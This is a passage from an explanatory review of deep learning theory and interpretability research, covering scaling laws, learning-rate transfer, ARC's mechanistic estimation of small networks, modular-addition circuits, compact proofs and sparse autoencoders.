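Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows both regimes in a network of ordinary size. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell. Someone examining the weights could find the three target neurons in the first network, but would find little except the random starting weights in the second. The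 output multiplier, which is chosen before training, can therefore determine how much structure there is for mechanistic analysis to find.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit, other than using fewer computing resources, that one could get in no other way.

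### Choosing a learning rate for a large model

The theory of wide networks gives developers a way to choose a large model's learning rate from tests on a small one. Finding a good rate takes many training runs, which are practical for a small model but not for a very large one, and the best rate normally changes with the width. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) summarises it, and adjusts the starting weights to match. The aim is for one training step to change a layer's activations by about the same proportion at any width. If 0.01 is the best rate for a network 128 neurons wide, the rule gives 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, for one 4,096 neurons wide.

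The rule works well in experiments. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best setting at width 128 was essentially optimal for wider models too. But according to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), earlier work had given only heuristic arguments that the best setting of a multi-layer network converges to a constant as the network gets wider. The first formal proof covers linear networks.

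Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning behind the rule in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. The rule assumes that a weight update lines up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In the language models they trained, this factor soon fell to about 1, whether the model was narrow or wide. After that, weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, kept the changes in activations similar across widths. Learning rates transferred well with the form of weight decay that counteracts the rule's own scaling, but poorly in longer runs with the form that leaves that scaling in place. Kosson and colleagues conclude that the rule mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that developers can largely replace it by raising the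 learning rate more slowly at the beginning.

The rule's prediction came true, but for most of training the derivation does not explain why, so this success is weak evidence for the theory that produced the rule. The theory also does not directly cover training on more data, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out. Researchers disagree about whether learning rates carry over to networks with more layers, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026).

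### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Among models of one general design, it falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of an earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted this formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

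N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or 2.53 after rounding. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about 100 times the computation, it gives 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 8% to 12%, and under the formula it could never exceed 16%.

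In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the standard form of such formulas on two large collections of training runs. Within the range of the fit, its error was about 0.8% on average. For models that were both larger and trained on more data than any in the fit, the error was 2.5% in one collection and 5.2% in the other. The formula adds one term for size and another for data, but in these runs increasing both together helped more than the separate effects suggest. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power reduced the errors on the larger models trained on more data to 2.3% and 0.7%, respectively.

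The curve is so flat that, by the formula above, a 2% difference in the loss of the ten-billion-parameter model corresponds to about a factor of two in computation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the standard form to four published collections of runs and then looked for other values of its five constants that fitted at least as well. They compared the resulting curves at up to 300 times the largest computation in the data. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Some of this spread arose because the usual fitting procedure had missed the best fit. But even in an artificial example with two fits certified to be within 1% of the best possible one, the factor was 75.

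A theory that predicted the exponents in advance would remove much of this ambiguity. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive one of them from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains chance correlations of about 1/√P, so a network can use real ones only up to the distance where they fall to that level, about P^(1/(2β)). The second is how quickly additional context stops helping to predict the next token. With a context of n tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ). The part of the loss that more data can remove should therefore fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

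For a collection of simple stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the data should then remove about 12% of the reducible loss. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the losses of networks trained on the two collections fell at rates consistent with these exponents, without tuning any constants to make them agree. They needed trained language models to estimate γ, although several architectures gave similar values. They tested the theory only where the usable context was a few dozen tokens long, whereas current models work with more than 100,000.

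Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data, and that differences between datasets change the constants in front. They attribute the loss falling with the cube root of training time to the way networks turn scores into probabilities. They attribute its fall with the cube root of model size to two terms, one inversely proportional to width and the other to depth. In support, they cite the data exponents from the original Chinchilla study (0.28) and its replication (0.37), which lie on either side of one third. The two theories partly concern different conditions, since Cagnetta and colleagues let only the amount of data limit the network, while Liu and Gore consider training in which every step uses new text. Still, researchers can predict the loss of a model they have not built, but do not agree on why the prediction works.

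### Regularities in weights and activations

Some laws concern the inside of the network. The one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6 had the loss (2w − 6)². Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance of w from 3 by 1 − 8η, where 8 is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the distance by 0.6. With η = 0.3, the factor is −1.4, and w overshoots 3 by more each time. The distance shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η. In large networks trained by gradient descent on all their data at once, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists have a good account of why it stops at that value, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

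Another regularity, neural collapse, appears in networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Towards the end of training, the activations of the last hidden layer bunch tightly around one point for each class, and these points are all equally far apart. In a fully collapsed network that distinguishes cats, dogs and lorries, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the point for cats is as far from the point for dogs as it is from the point for lorries. Theorists have shown that this arrangement minimises a common loss function when training includes a little weight decay. Neural collapse describes the final layer compactly, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise a cat.

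Networks also come to resemble one another. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis".

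To test whether vision and language models arrange their activations similarly, researchers give 1,024 pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. A neighbour-based measure finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many the two lists share. A global measure compares the similarities among all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wide networks get high global scores even when their activations are unrelated. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to measure the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision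 models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common global measure but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour-based measure.

They concluded that networks agree only about neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that the two measures differ in more than one way, because the first depends only on which items belong together, while the second also depends on how similar they are. They compared networks by the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, a global property, and ignored the lengths of the links. Agreement on these links also increased with capability. When they required the lengths to match fairly closely as well, less than 6% of the score remained, for both links and neighbours. So different networks largely come to agree on which things are related, but much less on how closely. Two models may both place a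 caption about a beach near one about a harbour and still answer a question about the beach differently.

### Objections to a general theory

The argument from incompressibility is weak against theories of training, because they are not meant to describe everything a network has learned. Simon and colleagues answer five other objections.

There is reason to keep looking for a theory of deep learning, even though decades of searching may lead a sceptic to conclude that none exists. Simon and colleagues argue that successful deep networks are recent, that experiments are now fast and inexpensive, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These points don't show that the search will succeed.

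A second worry is that solvable networks are much simpler than large language models. Proponents of this approach agree that building up to such models will take a long time, but point to "local theories" of single components that are already useful. The learning-rate rule partly supports them, since developers use it on large models. But Kosson and colleagues' findings show that a local theory can be useful and still be wrong about why it works.

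Simon and colleagues want a theory of both data and networks, and the evidence supports them over those who say we need only a theory of data. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived depend on the text, but the 200 neurons learned in two quite different ways from the same data.

AI may also understand itself before people understand it. One reply is that human scientists will probably make the main advances together with AI, but this forecast could turn out wrong. Another reply, which does not depend on the forecast, is that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems.

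The remaining objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, and place their theory furthest from psychology, which studies capabilities, personality and goals.

### Average loss and single prompts

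Three of the results do well on the four questions for judging an account:

| | Length | How a person checks it | New cases it predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | One equation | Deriving it, or training such a network | When the network learns each pattern, and its final output | None under the assumptions; varies by task for nonlinear networks |
| Learning-rate rule | One division | Training at several widths | A good learning rate for wider models | Small across widths; disputed for depth |
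| Scaling law | Five fitted numbers | Training a larger model | The average loss of larger models | About 0.8% within the fitted range, up to 5% far outside it |

The account extends to single outputs only for the linear network. Anyone who knows the patterns in the data can work out what the trained network will return for any input, so its behaviour is fully surveyable. For a language model, the average loss and how it changes with model size and data have become surveyable, but the response to a particular prompt has not, because none of the formulas includes the prompt as a variable.

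An average loss can also hide large, infrequent errors. Suppose that on one token in 1,000, a model gives the right answer a probability 22,000 times too low. This adds 10 to the loss on that token but only 0.01 to the average. For a model with a loss of 2.13, that is half a percent, less than the typical error of the scaling law. The law could hold as accurately as usual while the model failed badly on these tokens, and nobody could use the formula to tell which tokens they were.

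Much of the theory also averages over training runs. The starting weights are random, and the calculations for wide networks give the expected error for a typical set of them. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data from different starting weights, have the same predicted loss but may answer the same question differently.

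## Networks small enough to analyse completely

To explain why a particular network responds as it does to a particular input, researchers have to start from its weights. They have come closest to a complete explanation for networks with 10 to a few hundred thousand weights, trained on tasks such as comparing or adding numbers. Even for these networks, they have disagreed about how a network works and when an explanation is complete.

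### Explanation as estimation

ARC proposes that if training selected a network for its low loss, then explaining the network means estimating that loss, or in practice its accuracy, mechanistically, by deduction rather than measurement. Such an estimate can be poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten numbers can estimate its accuracy at 10%.

An example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict the definition is. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network returns 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. If inputs have 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a mechanistic estimator would put the average at 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it can count the hundred observed outputs but has no structural basis for assuming the rest are similar. If the network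 does return 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator can't give 1 without that explanation.

ARC judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. One is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat when a rough figure is enough, because about 450 runs can measure an accuracy near 95% to within one percentage point. But its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so measuring the same accuracy to within a tenth of a point takes about 45,000. Since an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, the comparison has to average over many networks, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

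The other measure is surprise accounting. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten. A good explanation leaves little surprise in the network's performance, but any coincidences the explanation relies on, such as two quantities being almost equal, also count towards the total. ARC calls an understanding full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes ten bits.

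### Ten weights

The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which for the ten-weight network is the smaller of two. This network has two hidden neurons, p and q, which start at 0. ARC's handmade version uses these matrices, with semicolons between rows:

input to hidden = (+1; −1)
hidden to hidden = (−1, +1; +1, −1)
hidden to output = (+1, −1; −1, +1)

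Written out, each new number x changes the hidden state as follows, and the final state gives two scores, or logits, one for each position:

new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
new q = ReLU(p − q − x)
logits = (p − q, q − p)

For the input (3, 5), the first number gives p = ReLU(3) = 3 and q = ReLU(−3) = 0. The second gives p = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The logits are therefore (2, −2). The first is higher, so the network correctly outputs the first position.

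| Input | (p, q) after the first number | (p, q) after the second | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| (5, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |

The handmade network is always right because, for any two numbers a and b, its final state is p = ReLU(b − a) and q = ReLU(a − b), and its output subtracts one from the other. The distance network has the same two opposed neurons but adds them.

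In the handmade network, the second logit minus the first is always 2a − 2b. In the trained network, the difference is c₁a − c₂b, where c₁ and c₂ are positive but vary between six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four of the wedges, c₁ and c₂ differ without affecting the answer. The other two contain the line a = b, where the answer has to switch, and in those wedges c₁ and c₂ agree to within about one part in 2,048.

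The trained network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly away from a = b. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges between the lines together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that these wedges cover. A full circle is 2π radians, which gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. A user can also tell from this account which inputs are risky, because the network goes wrong only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about one part in 2,000.

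ARC counts the surprise in this explanation by going through everything that it had to check:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of c₁ and c₂ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That c₁ and c₂ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise, because it works for any weights, and almost none remains once the calculation is done. ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to bring c₁ and c₂ close together, and regards the network as fully understood. That conclusion is a judgement, because nobody measured the optimisation directly. The only firm limit on it is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits in total at 32 bits each.

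### From 32 weights to 432

ARC's explanation of the ten-weight network goes through the regions one at a time. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, and the surprise of checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and takes sequences of three numbers. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work of analysing it. The network is 98.5% accurate, and ARC estimated this accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computing. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC's researchers think they "more-or-less" understand the network, and they used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

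The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to have almost no input from the other neurons, and to follow these rules approximately:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

With the sequence 3, 1, 5, they develop like this:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ |
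|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. Together they give the largest number so far (or 0, if all are negative). Neurons 1 and 6 use this to form "leave-one-out" maxima, each of which is the largest number left when one item is removed from the sequence. These are useful because removing an item changes the maximum only if that item is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the leave-one-out maxima are 5, 5 and 3.

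ARC extended the idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must work at least partly differently. ARC's analysis covered five of the 16. Most of the others have many more strong connections, and nobody could match them to neurons in the handmade network. The description of the five is also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC had no way to deal with these errors, so it could not turn the description into an adequate estimate of the 95.3%. It published the network as a challenge and said that matching sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

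Readers soon made some progress. One fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation. Another, Keane, found that the network became 100% accurate when all inputs except the largest two were set to zero, so its usual mistakes must depend on the smaller numbers. Silencing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Given this, the remaining computation is linear, and all the steps can be combined into one matrix. These analyses describe much more of the network than ARC's did, but they relied partly on observing activations, and neither deduced the accuracy from the weights.

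### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known attempt to explain a small network completely concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs as training data. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others for a long time, then quite suddenly got them right too, a pattern known as grokking.

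Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores a and b as the sines and cosines of their angles, and combines them with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Here w sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest possible value, 1, when c is the correct answer. With a single value of w, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five different values. A wrong answer that nearly ties on one of them does worse on the others.

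A sum of such cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also followed the algorithm through training. It developed gradually while the network still failed on new pairs, and performance on those pairs improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, an abrupt change in performance also followed a gradual change in the weights.

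In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks solve the same task differently. They called the trigonometric method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network places a and b on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9. Other sums have their own lines, which divide the disc like cuts through a pizza. An absolute value, which two opposed ReLU neurons can compute, removes the difference between the two ends of a line.

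The method fails for 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The score for c is accordingly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. Several values of w can cover one another's blind spots. The two explanations thus make different predictions that anyone can test: a Clock network should be equally confident about all pairs with the same sum, and a Pizza network should be less confident about some of them. But both have the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so finding that pattern in the logits does not by itself settle which algorithm a network uses.

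Zhong and colleagues found that which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how freely its attention could vary with the input. Some networks combined several algorithms or used others that had no circle. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, small changes in architecture can cause sharp transitions between qualitatively different methods. An explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another that does the same task equally well.

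Researchers knew what went into each network's MLP and what came out, but had no compact account of how hundreds of ReLU neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave one for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black boxes*. They showed that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

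### Proofs as a test of explanations

An explanation of a network can sound complete but omit much of what matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by turning them into proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so writing one requires knowing something about how the network treats them.

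These transformers have one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. ARC (2024) describes its own estimator for a network of this type and lists the network's seven matrices. Two put the numbers and their positions into the residual stream, two determine where the head attends, two determine what it copies from there, and one produces the output scores. In a trained network, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

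Somebody who knows this can shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network gets these right by a large enough margin, mixing in further numbers can't make it fail. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64³, or 262,144. Even shorter proofs replace matrices with simple patterns, such as "attention increases with the size of the number", and limit how much the real matrix can differ from the pattern.

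They wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding, and they gave weaker guarantees, but explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave stronger ones. The proofs are computer-assisted and not surveyable in Tymoczko's sense. They measure how much an explanation compresses the network, not whether a person can take it in.

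The main obstacle was noise in the trained matrices. Each matrix consists of a simple pattern and a remainder with no visible structure, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the remainder could cause. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. If four factors are each off by 10%, their product can be off by as much as 46%, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. If the errors go up or down at random, the typical figure is only about 20%. The difference between the worst case and the typical case becomes far larger over many matrix entries. A network may therefore be almost always right, and its explanation correct in outline, while the best short proof guarantees much lower accuracy. A stronger guarantee requires checking the remainder in detail, which makes the proof long again.

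Proof has nevertheless helped to settle a dispute about another family of small networks. These networks are trained to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks by generalising the Clock. In their account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and outputs the shuffle that matches the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on the same task and concluded instead that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to the third place.

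Both groups supported their explanations with experiments on the networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that neither explanation was complete enough to yield a useful guarantee of accuracy. They identified further structure that connects the two explanations. The matrices rearrange a finite set of vectors, and the shuffles that carry one vector to another form a coset. For networks trained on the 120 shuffles, a proof based on this fuller account ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It could not do this for the rest, some of which may work differently or have too much noise for the proof.

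### Estimates instead of guarantees

Mechanistic estimates come without a guarantee, so they don't have to allow for the worst case. They can treat errors as independent and mostly cancelling until an explanation gives a reason not to. ARC accepts that these assumptions are sometimes wrong, but expects that whenever they are, someone could point out the structure responsible.

Estimating a neuron's average activation from its weights can work better than sampling. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a curve is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling 10,000 inputs would take far more work and would typically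 be off by about 0.03.

After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe them by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second measure how activations vary together, and the third and higher measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order, from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth as much.

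However, the error may be much larger in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. Their networks have 4 hidden layers of width 256, so L/n is 1/64. With 32 layers of the same width, L/n would be 1/8 and, for K = 3, the conjectured limit on the squared error would be 512 times higher.

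That was the size of the networks in the first phase of a public contest that ARC held with the platform AIcrowd in 2026. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, although ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The census does not cover the methods at the top of the leaderboard, because their developers had not published them. For the second phase, which closed in October, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This brings L/n back to 1/64.

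All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which the next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low orders would miss them. The estimator would need "advice" about which ones to follow. In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that they did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

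In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director rates at less than 50-50. The history of mathematics gives some support to the second bet, since people have usually been able to explain the patterns they discovered. But they discovered those patterns by hand, and gradient descent finds much more complicated ones.

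Even if both bets succeed, people may not be able to follow the explanations. ARC intends them for an algorithm to read, and allows them to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The algorithm could use such an explanation to predict accurately how often a network fails, but the network's behaviour would still not be surveyable.

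## Reading the parts of large language models: neurons and learned features

ARC's researchers worked out from the weights that one neuron in their 432-weight network holds the largest of the numbers that came before the latest one. Nobody could go through a large language model this way. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. Researchers instead run such a model on a lot of text, collect the passages on which a neuron is most active, and look for something the passages share. If they find it, they can label the neuron.

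Sharkey and colleagues compare early work of this kind to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known one, in an image classifier, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face or front of a car" may correctly predict when the neuron is active, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together. In a network full of such neurons, a person could hardly follow a computation from one layer to the next.

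### Three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Each feature has a direction, a fixed set of numbers that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present.

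Three features fit into two numbers if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the stored pair by the feature's direction, number by number, adds the two products and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Stored pair | Sums for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
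| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it comes back perfectly, because the ReLU removes the traces it leaves in the sums for the other two. When two are active, they interfere and each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

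Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.004. A network that gave A and B one number each and ignored C would have an error of 0.05. If each feature is present half the time, ignoring C gives the lower error, 0.50 against 0.56.

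Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were rarely absent, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network with more numbers has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

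In the triangle, the first stored number changes whenever any of the three features is present. Anyone labelling the two numbers separately would find them polysemantic, even though the features are distinct. This makes superposition an attractive explanation of the cat-and-car neuron, but Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated it only in small networks with artificial data. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

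### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. If x stands for the activations, the standard version computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here z has one number for each item on the list, which measures how strongly the item is present, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one item. The result, x̂, is a reconstruction of x. Training minimises the average of

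loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

over many pieces of text, where m is the length of the list. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges a price, λ, for every unit of activity, so the autoencoder tends to use few items at a time.

In the triangle example, the penalty favours a list containing the triangle's three directions. Suppose the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), which means that feature B is present. An autoencoder with that list needs one item at strength 1, so its penalty is λ. With the four directions along the axes instead, it could reconstruct the activations just as well, but it would need two items, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and its penalty would be 1.37λ.

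In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The autoencoders describe 2,304 numbers with a list of 73,728 items, called features, and the researchers aimed for between 80 and 320 active features per token. Researchers label features as they would label neurons, usually with the help of another language model. Early autoencoders had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input instead of copying activations.

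### Doubts about learned features

The reconstruction is never exact, and researchers can measure how much the error matters by feeding the reconstruction back into the model and seeing how much worse the model becomes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream reduced a model's ability to predict text to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the point but thought the conversion into computation was hard to do well. An explanation built on those features would have missed much of what makes a good model better than a mediocre one.

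Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

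A random network computes nothing useful, but it responds to the same word in a similar way each time, and an autoencoder can detect this. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. So the autoencoders found something different in trained models, but the standard score did not reflect the difference. The score measures whether a description fits a feature, and doesn't show whether training produced the feature or whether the model uses it.

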